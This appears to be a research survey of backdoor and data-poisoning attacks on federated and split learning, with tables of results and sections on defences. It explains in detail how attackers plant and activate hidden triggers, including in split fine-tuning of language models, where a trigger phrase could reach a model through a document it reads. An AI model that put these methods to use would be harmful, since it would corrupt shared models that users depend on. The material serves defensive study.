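| 1 | Whole trigger | 0.6 |
| 4 | One piece each | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 |
| 4 | Whole trigger | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 |

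The third row shows that the attack works because of the three extra attackers. Comparing only the first two rows would wrongly attribute its success to dividing the trigger.

Lian and colleagues checked nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found this third comparison in none of them. In November 2026 they reported 875 training runs designed to make it. They paired the runs so that the two attacks being compared had the same clients, data and sequence of client selections, and they repeated each comparison with five random seeds.

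The main experiment had 100 clients with uneven data, and the server picked ten at random in each round. The malicious clients attacked for 200 rounds without scaling up their updates, so four attackers sent about 80 malicious updates in total, compared with about 20 for one attacker. The attackers then left, and honest clients trained the model for another 100 rounds, during which a weak backdoor would fade. The table shows success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and the bars close together, as in DBA.

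| Attackers | What each one trains on | Success when the attack ends | Success after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole trigger | 51.5 | 17.2 |
| 4 | Whole trigger | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| 4 | One piece | 86.4 | 43.6 |
| 4 | Two neighbouring pieces | 88.4 | 56.6 |
| 4 | Whole trigger, on a quarter as many images | 80.6 | 45.0 |

Using four attackers instead of one raised the success rate by about 36 points at both times. Dividing the trigger among the four made almost no difference to the success rate at first but lowered it by about 10 points later. The attack in the last row uses the same number of trigger pixels as the divided attack, rather than the same number of poisoned images, and its backdoor lasted about as well. Giving each client two pieces used half as many trigger pixels as training on the whole trigger, and the backdoor lasted about as long.

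Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised average success by 7.5 to 83.4 points across all their comparisons, and success rose with every seed. The largest gain came with 14 attackers; with four, the largest gain was 64.6 points. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed success by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

The second range covers only comparisons in which local training could be tuned equally for both attacks. In the main experiment, Lian and colleagues had chosen the number of local epochs to suit attackers with the whole trigger. With two epochs, the divided attack often failed to plant any backdoor in a small convolutional network, and on MNIST it trailed the whole-trigger attack by as much as 56 points. When each attack was run at its best setting, which was six epochs for both, the divided attack did slightly better. An unsuitable training setting can therefore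 be mistaken for a weakness of dividing the trigger.

Lian and colleagues also repeated the test behind DBA's claim of persistence, this time on CIFAR-10. The attackers sent scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and honest training followed. After 100 rounds, DBA was 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who had sent one update, which agrees with the original finding. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. A single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four, and so also beat DBA. DBA seems to have lasted longer because it made four injections rather than because they came from different clients.

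More elaborate divisions gave small gains. A trigger split into four pieces allows 14 combinations of one, two or three pieces. In a test on CIFAR-10, 14 attackers each trained on a different combination. Their success rate was 1 point higher than that of 14 attackers using the whole trigger when the attack ended, and 9 points higher after 100 honest rounds. Using 14 attackers instead of one raised success by 49 points at the end of the attack and by 58 points after the honest rounds.

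These tests also didn't support the claim that dividing the trigger makes the attack stealthier. On CIFAR-10 with the bars close together, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust held the divided attack to between 3% and 9%, while attackers with the whole trigger reached between 9% and 28%. The defences accepted updates from the divided attack no more often than the others. Lian and colleagues didn't test RFA or FoolsGold, so their results don't directly contradict the original ones for those two defences.

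All of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small pixel patches. The server used plain averaging except in the defence tests. Lian and colleagues did not test text triggers or optimised triggers such as those of A3FL and DOPA. The results don't apply directly to colluding parties in vertical federated learning.

### What the model learns from the pieces

DBA's design suggests that the model learns one trigger made of four parts. Xie and colleagues illustrated this with a handwritten 4 that the model still recognised when it carried any single bar, but classified as a 2 when it carried all four.

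Lian and colleagues, however, measured the success rate of every combination of pieces and found that no model needed all four. The best single piece had a median success rate 86% as high as that of the whole trigger in models trained on separate pieces, and 19% as high in models trained on the whole trigger. One piece alone succeeded at least 80% of the time in 19 of the 60 models from the divided attack and in none of the 60 from the whole-trigger attack.

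This makes sense because a client that trains on only one bar must continue until that bar alone produces the target class. In the example above, that bar has to add 6 points. A client that trains on all four bars can stop when they add 6 points together, perhaps 1.5 each, which leaves a single bar short of the 2 points it needs. Dividing the trigger therefore tends to plant several backdoors that lead to the same class.

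The backdoor may therefore still work when part of the trigger is hidden or cropped out, and a defender who tests only the whole trigger could miss a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues checked fifteen published papers that used DBA to test a defence or as a baseline for another attack, and none tested the pieces separately.

### Why the position of the pieces matters

The divided attack won easily when Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the four corners of the image, but usually not when the same bars were close together. If the effects of the pieces added up, four bars worth 6 points each would add 24 points, which should be enough for an easy win in either layout. The table shows how many points the divided attack gained or lost compared with the same four attackers using the whole trigger, after 100 honest rounds. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs.

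| Dataset and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |

The corner layout helped the divided attack much more than the whole-trigger attack. In the first row, moving the bars raised the success rate from 43.6% to 72.1% for the divided attack, but only from 53.2% to 55.5% for the whole-trigger attack.

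Lian and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but the surroundings of each bar may matter. The early layers of a convolutional network process small areas of the image. When the bars are close together, a client trains on one bar next to ordinary background, but at prediction time the same area also contains parts of other bars. The network may respond less strongly to this pattern than to four separate bars. Bars in the corners have the same surroundings in training and at prediction time, so their effects may add up more easily. Attackers who train on the whole trigger have no such mismatch in either layout, which would explain why moving the bars hardly affected their results.

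With the bars only 8 pixels apart, the divided attack gained 3.8 points on CIFAR-10, much less than with the bars in the corners. Distance may explain only part of this difference, because the corner layout also puts the bars near the edges of the image. Testing widely spaced bars away from the edges would help to separate the two effects.

Xie and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2020. In their tests, DBA did poorly with the bars in the corners, and they suggested that the model couldn't recognise a trigger whose parts were so far apart. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that one piece is often enough. Xie and colleagues also used one scaled update per attacker, whereas Lian and colleagues tested the corners only with repeated, unscaled updates. The corner layout also failed in Lian and colleagues' own tests on small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, where it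 trailed by about 63 points with two local epochs, and they didn't repeat that test with more epochs.

The layout also affected how well the backdoor survived repair. Lian and colleagues gave the server 100 clean images and tried three methods on CIFAR-10 models. Further training on the clean images did little to weaken the backdoor, with or without first removing inactive parts of the network. The third method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes the model choose the target class, then trains the model to correctly classify images containing that pattern. It reduced the whole trigger's success rate to between 12% and 58%, but lowered main task accuracy by about 6 to 10 percentage points.

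With ResNet-18 and the bars close together, the divided attack succeeded 12% of the time after repair with Neural Cleanse, and the whole-trigger attack succeeded 21% of the time. With the bars in the corners, the rates were 58% and 35%, so the divided attack's lead grew from 7 points before the repair to 23 points after it. Its best single piece now succeeded only 11% of the time, so the remaining backdoor depended on several pieces together. None of the 30 models lost the whole trigger but kept a working piece after repair, an outcome Lian and colleagues had worried about.

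The evidence on layout and repair is weaker than the evidence for the main comparison. Lian and colleagues planned these tests after seeing the main results and describe them as exploratory. Five seeds are also too few to reach conventional significance, because the two-sided p-value is 0.0625 even if all five agree.

### Attackers with different targets

Malicious clients may also have different goals. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give the example of competing companies that jointly train a recommendation model and might each try to promote their own products. The researchers tested up to eight uncoordinated attackers, each with its own trigger and target class.

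The attackers took part continuously without scaling their updates. The table shows the first attacker's success rate in per cent as others joined, and the average for all eight attackers. Following one attacker tests interference better than comparing averages, because some later triggers were weaker to begin with.

| Dataset | Alone | With 1 other | With 3 others | With 5 others | With 7 others | Average of all 8 |
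|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8 | 96.4 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 84.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.4 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 86.5 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.3 | 45.4 | 41.0 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 76.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 93.6 | 89.3 | 77.4 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the three simpler datasets, most of the backdoors could coexist. On Tiny-ImageNet, every backdoor failed when there were eight attackers, and main task accuracy fell to 38%, from 52% with one attacker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to learn 200 classes and several backdoors at once. The proportion of attackers may also matter, because if the server still chose ten clients per round, eight of them were malicious. The CIFAR-10 row is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives an average of 86% for a single attacker.

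Interference was much stronger when the attackers took turns, each sending one update scaled up 100 times. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, then mostly disappeared before the next attacker's turn ten rounds later. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the average attack success rate was below 4% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 28% on Fashion-MNIST. On Tiny-ImageNet, only the last trigger still worked, and main task accuracy was only 0.5%.

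Liu, Man and colleagues (2024), in *Act in Collusion*, studied the same problem for one attacker who controls three clients and gives each a different trigger and target. In a test on traffic signs, each new backdoor sharply weakened an earlier one. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, and a simple case shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose the classes are dog, plane and ship, and the model can't yet tell two triggers apart. It gives an image with either trigger a 90% chance of being a plane and a 10% chance of being a ship. The gradients for the class scores are then

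$$\text{target plane: } (0,\ -0.1,\ 0.1) \qquad\qquad \text{target ship: } (0,\ 0.9,\ -0.9)$$

The second client lowers the plane score for features that both triggers share, which undoes the first client's work. When Liu and colleagues compared the three clients' gradients for the last layer, the cosine similarities were −0.11, −0.17 and −0.04. These values are only slightly negative, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular and cancelled little. The clients also scaled up their updates, so each may have overwritten part of the previous one's work, as in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

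Liu and colleagues propose two remedies. First, each client changes a different colour channel and a different range of spatial frequencies, so that the triggers are easy to tell apart. Second, each client also trains on a few images with the other clients' triggers and targets, a step called backdoor replay. With both changes, every backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time, while some backdoors planted by earlier methods had success rates below 50% or close to zero. Replay only works if the clients cooperate. It also has three clients train each backdoor instead of one, so part of the gain may again come from having more attackers behind each trigger.

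In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the malicious clients avoid the conflict by all using the same set of triggers, one for each class:

1. They train honestly until the shared model has almost converged.
2. For each class, every malicious client looks for a faint pattern, as large as the image, that makes the model more confident about its own images of that class.
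3. The clients average their patterns for each class and repeat the search from the averages.
4. They add the plane pattern to images of planes, the ship pattern to images of ships, and so on, and continue training without changing any labels.

At prediction time, adding the plane pattern to a dog should make the model classify it as a plane. On CIFAR-10, the success rate varied with the target class and reached almost 95% for the best one. Hao and colleagues also report a "zero-shot" attack that used transferred triggers and succeeded 77% of the time. As with SPA, some of that success may come from weaknesses the model already had.

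## How the training structure affects whether the backdoor activates

A backdoor that survives training changes predictions only if someone feeds the trigger to the finished model. How hard that is depends on who runs the model and who supplies its inputs.

### The trigger's path to the output

A passive party in vertical federated learning can activate a backdoor most easily, because it takes part in every prediction. The active party requests embeddings by customer ID, so the attacker can add the trigger to the embeddings of chosen customers and leave the rest unchanged. Liu and colleagues' survey of split fine-tuning describes an attack called PPoison, in which the attacker adds a layer after its bottom model. The layer passes embeddings through unchanged until the attacker turns it on, when it converts any embedding into one that the server's model assigns to the target class.

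The attacker has to stay in the partnership to activate the backdoor, though. If the active party switches to another supplier of features, the attacker can no longer send the trigger.

In horizontal federated learning, the backdoor remains in the shared model at least for a while after the attacker's client leaves. But other clients run that model on inputs the attacker doesn't control, so someone has to add the trigger before the model receives the image, for example by wearing sunglasses or editing the file. Published success rates leave out this step because the evaluator adds the trigger to every test image. If a camera captures the sunglasses clearly in 60% of photographs and the backdoor works on 90% of those, the attacker gets the intended answer only 54% of the time.

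In split learning, a malicious server can't access the client's input. It needs a trigger only once the client runs the whole model alone. An input containing the trigger must then pass through the client's first layers before it reaches the layers the server altered.

A client in split learning can alter its own inputs and embeddings at prediction time. This helps an attacker when someone else relies on the prediction, for example when a clinic sends embeddings of scans to an insurer's server for approval. To change another client's predictions, the attacker has to get a trigger into that client's inputs, as a client in horizontal federated learning does.

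| Attacker | Who adds the trigger | What the trigger passes through | Where it can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive party | The attacker | The top model, after the attacker's own bottom model if it is an input trigger | The other parties' embeddings may outweigh it |
| Horizontal client, one shared model | Whoever supplies the input | The whole shared model | A poor photograph may spoil it, or later training may weaken its effect |
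| Horizontal client, personalised models | Whoever supplies the input | Shared layers, then layers that the victim trained alone | The victim's own layers may not link it to the target class |
| Split server, once the client runs the model alone | Whoever supplies the input | The client's first layers, the server's altered layers and sometimes the client's last layers | The first layers may encode it differently from the server's surrogate |

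### Moving the cut in hybrid training

In SplitFed, the cut layer determines how much of this path a malicious client can alter directly. Two studies moved the cut and measured how much poisoning reduced general accuracy, but neither measured backdoors or used a trigger.

*Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) gave the attacker control of 20% of the clients. Each malicious client took the average honest update to the lower layers and shifted it as far from its original value as the server's aggregation rule would allow. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when the server used trimmed mean. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

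| Network and dataset | Smallest client part | Middle | Largest client part | Ordinary federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.1 | 29.4 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| Small network, FEMNIST | 0.0 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

Khan and colleagues explain that a client with more weights can more easily hide a harmful change. In their summary, SplitFed reduces the damage fivefold compared with federated learning, but for AlexNet this holds only for the earliest cut. With the latest cut, SplitFed lost almost as much accuracy as ordinary federated learning.

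Ismail and Shukla (2023), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, changed labels rather than weights. Five clients trained a model to recognise types of heartbeat from electrocardiograms, and two of them gave all their samples the same label. Accuracy fell from 89% to 34% when each client held two layers, and to 26.5% when each held three. On MNIST, with four malicious clients out of ten, accuracy fell from about 96% to 90% with two client layers and to 86% with four.

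A later cut made the damage worse in both studies, but in the heartbeat test most of the damage already occurred with the earlier cut. A likely reason is that SplitFed clients send their labels to the main server, so false labels also corrupt the server's layers wherever the cut is. In a related comparison of two versions of SplitFed, Liu and colleagues report that label flipping did more harm when the server updated its layers after each client in turn than when it averaged the updates from all clients.

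This distinction probably carries over to backdoors. A malicious client that relies on editing weights has fewer of them to edit when the cut is early. But a dirty-label attacker can send the embedding of a dog image containing the trigger with the label "plane", and the server's layers will train directly on that pair. An early cut may do little to stop this. The accuracy figures can't show whether it does, because a successful backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

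The cut affects a malicious server differently, because a longer client part puts more layers unknown to the server between it and the trigger. Moving one more convolutional layer to the client stopped the surrogate-client attack of Tajalli and colleagues.

### When each client keeps its own classifier

In ordinary horizontal federated learning, every client ends up with the same model. If clients' data differ a lot, that model may suit none of them well, so personalised federated learning lets each client adapt it. One common design, FedPer, divides the network into a feature encoder and a classifier. The server averages the encoders, while each client trains its own classifier and never shares it. Client $i$ therefore predicts with $h_i(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the shared encoder and $h_i$ is the client's classifier.

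A malicious client can influence the feature extractor $\phi$ but not any other client's classifier $h_i$. Suppose the trigger changes the final features by $u = (0, 3)$, and the attacker's classifier computes the plane score with weights $(2, 2)$. The trigger then raises the attacker's plane score by 6 points. An honest client might use weights of $(2, 0.2)$, because the second feature is a weak indicator of planes in its own images. For that client the trigger adds only 0.6 points, which is too few if a typical dog image needs 2 to be classified as a plane.

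*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why the classifiers differ. Clients hold different data, and the attacker makes its own classifier differ further by poisoning it. In the example, the attacker's second weight may be as high as 2 only because its classifier has learned to recognise the trigger by training on triggered images. The server never receives that classifier.

BapFL, their attack, prevents the attacker's classifier from learning anything about the trigger. In each training step, the attacker:

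1. updates its encoder and classifier on clean samples, as an honest client would;
2. adds random noise to the classifier's weights;
3. updates only the encoder on triggered samples labelled with the target class.

The third step amounts to

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\ell\big(h_{\psi+\epsilon}(\phi(\tilde x)),\,t\big)\Big], \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma)$$

where $\psi$ stands for the attacker's classifier weights and $\epsilon$ for the noise. The classifier can't adapt to the trigger, so the encoder has to make triggered images look like planes to a classifier trained only on clean data.

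The noisy classifiers stand in for those of the other clients. Suppose clean training gives the attacker weights of $(2, 1)$. Feature changes of $(0, 6)$ and $(2, 2)$ then each add 6 points. If noise moves each weight by up to 0.5, $(0, 6)$ adds between 3 and 9 points, while $(2, 2)$ adds between 4 and 8. Training against the noise favours $(2, 2)$ because its effect varies less. For the honest client with weights of $(2, 0.2)$, $(2, 2)$ adds 4.4 points, compared with 1.2 for $(0, 6)$.

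Ye and colleagues tested the attack with 50 clients, two of them malicious. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the last 50 rounds. In the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, malicious clients trained on triggered data and multiplied their updates by five.

| Attack and data | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack with scaled updates | About 37 | About 39 | About 23 |
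| BapFL without noise | 78.46 | 71.52 | 49.30 |
| BapFL | 94.21 | 80.93 | 58.89 |
| BapFL, very uneven data | 46.82 | 35.58 | 18.25 |
| BapFL, fairly even data | 99.96 | 99.93 | 68.27 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping triggered samples away from the classifier, and the noise added another 9 to 16 points. The last two rows support the explanation based on differing classifiers. When clients held very different mixtures of classes, their classifiers differed more, and even BapFL often failed.

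In another test on MNIST, clients discarded their classifiers and trained new ones on clean data, without changing the encoder. The attack still succeeded 89% of the time. Since the new classifiers were not trained on triggered images, the encoder must have been giving those images features that any classifier would need to recognise the target class.

How much of the network stays private also matters. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found that sharing the first six of eleven layers, instead of seven, reduced the earlier attacks' success by over 40% and accuracy by only about one point. Protection also depends on which layers stay private. FedBN offered almost no protection. In this method, each client keeps only its batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, and still shares the classifier.

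The two malicious clients had a lot of influence in these experiments because they supplied two of the five updates the server used in every round once the attack had begun. With a single attacker, BapFL still reached attack success rates of 90%, 74% and 54% on the three datasets. When the malicious clients attacked only every sixteenth round, success fell sharply unless they also scaled up their updates.

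### When clients fine-tune the shared model

Clients can also share the whole model and then fine-tune it on their own data. The shared model may link the trigger to the target class, but a client's clean data contain no triggered images to maintain that link. *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) attributes the resulting loss of the backdoor to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose one skill while it trains on another.

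A first-order approximation shows when this happens. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean samples, and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on triggered samples labelled with the target class. One step of fine-tuning on clean data changes the weights by $-\eta g_c$, so the backdoor loss changes by about

$$\Delta \ell_b \approx -\eta\, g_c\cdot g_b$$

If $g_c=(1, 2)$ and $g_b=(-2, 0.5)$, their dot product is −1, and a step with $\eta=0.1$ raises the backdoor loss by 0.1. If the attacker finds a trigger for which $g_b=(0.8, 1.5)$, the dot product is 3.8 and the same step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.38, so the honest client strengthens the backdoor by training on its own clean data.

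This is the idea behind PFedBA, the attack that Lyu and colleagues propose. The attacker fixes the trigger's position and optimises its pattern $\delta$ on the latest shared model, using two objectives:

$$\min_\delta \sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,t\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\delta \sum_{(x,y)}\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x),t)-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big\rVert_2$$

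The sum on the left aligns the losses by finding a pattern that the model already tends to assign to the target class, and the sum on the right aligns the gradients. In the first round of the attack, the attacker minimises the loss and then the distance between the gradients. In later rounds it minimises only the distance between the gradients. It then trains its local model on clean and triggered data in the usual way.

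The two gradients can also be close because both are nearly zero. This happens when the model classifies the clean image correctly and already confidently assigns the triggered one to the target class. Fine-tuning is then unlikely to substantially change the weights that the trigger relies on.

Lyu and colleagues tested PFedBA on ten personalisation methods with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The table shows success rates in per cent for two of these methods. In plain poisoning, malicious clients trained on a fixed trigger without scaling their updates. N-BaIoT contains network traffic from household devices, some of them infected with malware.

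| Dataset | Plain poisoning, fine-tuned model | PFedBA, fine-tuned model | Plain poisoning, private classifier | PFedBA, private classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.6 | 97.4 | 29.1 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7 | 98.7 | 59.8 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 84.9 | 99.9 |
| N-BaIoT | 92.7 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 100.0 |

Across all ten methods and four datasets, PFedBA succeeded at least 82% of the time. Its success rates on CIFAR-10 and N-BaIoT were lowest with a version of Per-FedAvg, which trains the shared model to be a good starting point for fine-tuning.

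Personalisation didn't reliably stop even plain poisoning. After fine-tuning, plain poisoning succeeded less than half the time on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but more than 80% of the time on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning lasted only one pass through the local data for Fashion-MNIST and N-BaIoT and five for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so these results don't show how well PFedBA would work on a device that keeps training for months. The approximation above holds only for small changes to the weights, so an alignment fitted to the current shared model could disappear after enough training.

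The private-classifier results look very different from those of Ye and colleagues. In their main test, with two malicious clients, no earlier attack exceeded about 23% on CIFAR-10, although the attack with scaled updates reached 48% with five. The difference may be partly because Ye and colleagues kept five layers private, while a private classification head can be as small as one layer. The triggers and the numbers of attackers also differed.

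The attack seems to need both loss alignment and gradient alignment, at least when the server also uses a defence. With Per-FedAvg and either of two server defences, leaving out loss alignment reduced the attack's success rate from over 89% to below 11%. With a private classifier and a defence, leaving out gradient alignment reduced it from over 87% to below 27%.

### When clients share only class averages

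Prototype-based federated learning gives a malicious client even less to work with. Clients don't send weights. Each one computes a prototype for every class it has, which is the average feature vector of its samples in that class, and the server averages the prototypes. A client then trains its own model on

$$\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert \phi(x)-\bar P^{(y)}\big\rVert_2$$

where $\bar P^{(y)}$ is the shared prototype for the sample's true class. The second term pulls the client's dogs towards everyone else's dogs in feature space.

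*BAPFL* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the earlier BapFL attack, first tests ordinary poisoning on MNIST. The poisoning succeeded more than 80% of the time in standard federated learning but only about 10–20% of the time in prototype-based federated learning. The researchers found two reasons for the difference. A poisoned prototype influences an honest client's features but not its final decision layer, and some clients have no samples of the target class, so their models never learn to predict it. The attack worked better when the researchers gave every client some samples of that class.

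To make the most of its influence on features, the attacker in BAPFL drives honest clients' clean samples away from triggered ones. Suppose the shared prototype for dogs is $(4, 0)$ and triggered dogs have an average of $(3, 2)$. The attacker reflects that average across the line through the shared prototype and submits $(3, -2)$ as its dog prototype. If nine honest clients submit $(4, 0)$, the new shared prototype is $(3.9, -0.2)$, and its distance from the triggered dogs' average grows from 2.24 to 2.38. Honest clients then train the features of their clean dogs towards the new prototype. The attacker repeats the procedure each round, so triggered dogs gradually come to resemble clean dogs less in the model's features.

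The attacker also optimises a trigger for each possible target class, so that the model represents triggered images close to the shared prototype of that class. This helps with missing classes only by giving the attacker more targets to choose from. If a client's training data contains no planes, no trigger will make its model predict "plane", so the attacker has to choose a class that the client does have. Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker may know which classes those are.

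The test used 20 clients with about five classes each. The table gives attack success rates (%) with two malicious clients. The middle column shows results for the reflected prototypes combined with DBA, which divides a trigger among several clients.

| Dataset | DBA | DBA with reflected prototypes | BAPFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 38.5 | 62.2 | 87.1 |
| FEMNIST | 11.7 | 60.3 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3 | 45.6 | 77.4 |

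With eight malicious clients, BAPFL reached 91%, 89% and 82%. Its main task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was up to about 6 points lower than DBA's, but there was little difference on the other two datasets.

Honest clients' models can't learn to recognise the trigger as such, because prototypes don't describe it and the clients never receive weights trained on it. BAPFL therefore has to rely on features that the honest models share with the attacker's, which makes its trigger resemble an adversarial example. The poisoning still matters, as the middle column shows, because it moves the honest models' representation of a dog away from the images the attacker will use.

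### When the feature extractor never changes

In federated transfer learning, the server trains a network on public data, freezes its feature extractor and sends it to the clients, who together train only the classification layers. Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let's focus* that this makes ordinary triggers ineffective. In other kinds of federated learning, poisoned images can train the extractor to respond to a white square. A frozen extractor keeps only the features it learned from the public data, and a white square may barely activate them.

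Their attack builds the trigger out of features that the extractor already knows:

1. The attacker uses Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of an image most affect a prediction, to find the most important regions of an image from another class.
2. It replaces those regions with random noise.
3. It adjusts the noise until the image, labelled as the target class, produces nearly the same gradient as real images of that class.

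With $x_t$ for a real image of the target class, the last step minimises

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_w\,\ell(f_w(\tilde x),t),\ \nabla_w\,\ell(f_w(x_t),t)\big)$$

PFedBA also matches gradients, but it compares triggered images with clean images of every class under their true labels. The attack discussed here compares them only with images of the target class, so the trigger comes to condense the features that the extractor uses to recognise that class, such as planes. A second version of this attack adds a penalty for visible changes, because the trigger otherwise covers much of what makes the image recognisable.

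Arazzi and colleagues report an average success rate of 80% and a maximum of 96.7%. They used nine datasets of images and text, including three medical ones. For text, they chose the trigger's position with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction.

A frozen extractor also helps the attacker because every client has an identical copy that won't change. The attacker can see exactly how a victim's model will encode the trigger, without needing a surrogate for that part of the network. Only the classification layers can change during training.

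Activation is more demanding because the trigger's position depends on the image. The attacker has to run Grad-CAM on each new input and edit it digitally, so a printed sticker wouldn't work. As with SPA, the poisoning may also account for only part of the attack's success, because an unpoisoned model might also classify the image as a plane once condensed plane features cover the dog. Arazzi and colleagues warn that a very strong alteration starts to resemble targeted data poisoning.

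### Split fine-tuning of language models

When discussing split fine-tuning of language models, Liu and colleagues cover backdoor attacks including VILLAIN, IBAS, SFI and Dullahan. The published success rates for these attacks were measured on classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on a language model, which produces a sequence of words instead of one of ten classes.

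Some of the structural differences seen in image classification should carry over to text. A client with both the text and the labels can add a trigger phrase to its training examples and change their labels. A server can't edit the text that a client later types, so it faces the same obstacle as in image classification.

Other differences favour the server. When a model learns to predict the next word, the labels are the input text shifted by one position, so sending them to the server reveals the text itself. The server then learns which phrases are common enough to turn up in later inputs. U-shaped fine-tuning avoids this by keeping the labels with the client.

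Many fine-tuning methods update only a small share of the weights and leave the rest as published, much like the frozen extractor in federated transfer learning. An attacker could study the unchanged layers in advance to find a phrase that they already encode in a way that would suit a trigger. An image trigger needs pixel-level access, but anyone who can get a sentence containing the phrase into a document that the model reads could activate the backdoor.

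## How defenders detect or weaken these backdoors

A defender can check only what it receives or controls, such as clients' updates, embeddings, or changes to its own layers. Most published defences assume that attackers are a minority, and that whatever most clients or samples have in common is therefore probably benign.

### Comparing model updates

In horizontal federated learning, all clients start a round from the same model, so the server can compare their updates directly. Suppose three honest clients return (1.0, 0.1), (0.9, −0.1) and (1.1, 0), and a malicious client returns (0.4, 1.2). The honest updates are at most 0.22 apart, and the malicious one is at least 1.25 from each of them, so a rule such as Krum rejects it.

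Honest updates can also look unusual. A client whose photographs are nearly all of ships will pull the model in a different direction from other clients. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this causes false alarms. On unevenly divided data, FLAME caught almost every malicious client but also flagged about 32% of the honest ones. On CIFAR-100, it reduced main task accuracy from 70% to 57%.

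FedSurrogate, their own defence, compares only the layers on which clients disagree most. Backdoors often change just a few layers, and a comparison of whole models can hide this. For example, the updates (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine distance of only 0.01. If the last two numbers belong to one layer, the distance for that layer alone is 1. In each round, the server:

1. calculates the average cosine distance between clients' updates for every layer and selects the five layers with the largest distances;
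2. groups clients by their updates to those layers, trusting the largest group if it contains more than half of the clients;
3. scores every client on a fixed set of later layers, averages the scores over rounds, and uses them to remove doubtful clients from the trusted group and rescue some of the others;
4. replaces the five selected layers of each remaining suspect with those of the most similar trusted client.

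The server weights these repaired updates at 0.3 and those from rescued clients at 0.7, compared with 1 for the trusted group. A client whose update was suspicious in five layers can therefore still contribute what it learned in the others.

The third step has an unresolved problem. Abacha and colleagues write that honest clients should score high, but their algorithm rescues clients with low scores and removes those with high ones. If $g_j$ is a client's update and $g^*$ the average update, the score simplifies to

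$$\hat{s}_j=\frac{(g_j-g^*)\cdot g^*}{\lVert g_j-g^*\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert}$$

The score is positive when a client moves further than average in the common direction. In the experiments, malicious clients trained for five local epochs and honest clients for two, which may have given the malicious clients high scores. If so, the algorithm could work for a different reason from the one given, and an attacker who trained for only two epochs might be harder to catch.

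The tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious. The table shows percentages averaged over three attacks: one with a whole trigger, one with a divided trigger, and Neurotoxin.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLAME | Accuracy, FedSurrogate | Success, no defence | Success, FLAME | Success, FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
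| Fashion-MNIST | 90.1 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 81.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 76.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

FedSurrogate stopped the attacks about as well as FLAME and kept accuracy higher, because it flagged only 1–9% of honest clients. In tests that removed parts of the defence, removing the rescue step lowered accuracy the most, by about 1.6 points on CIFAR-10.

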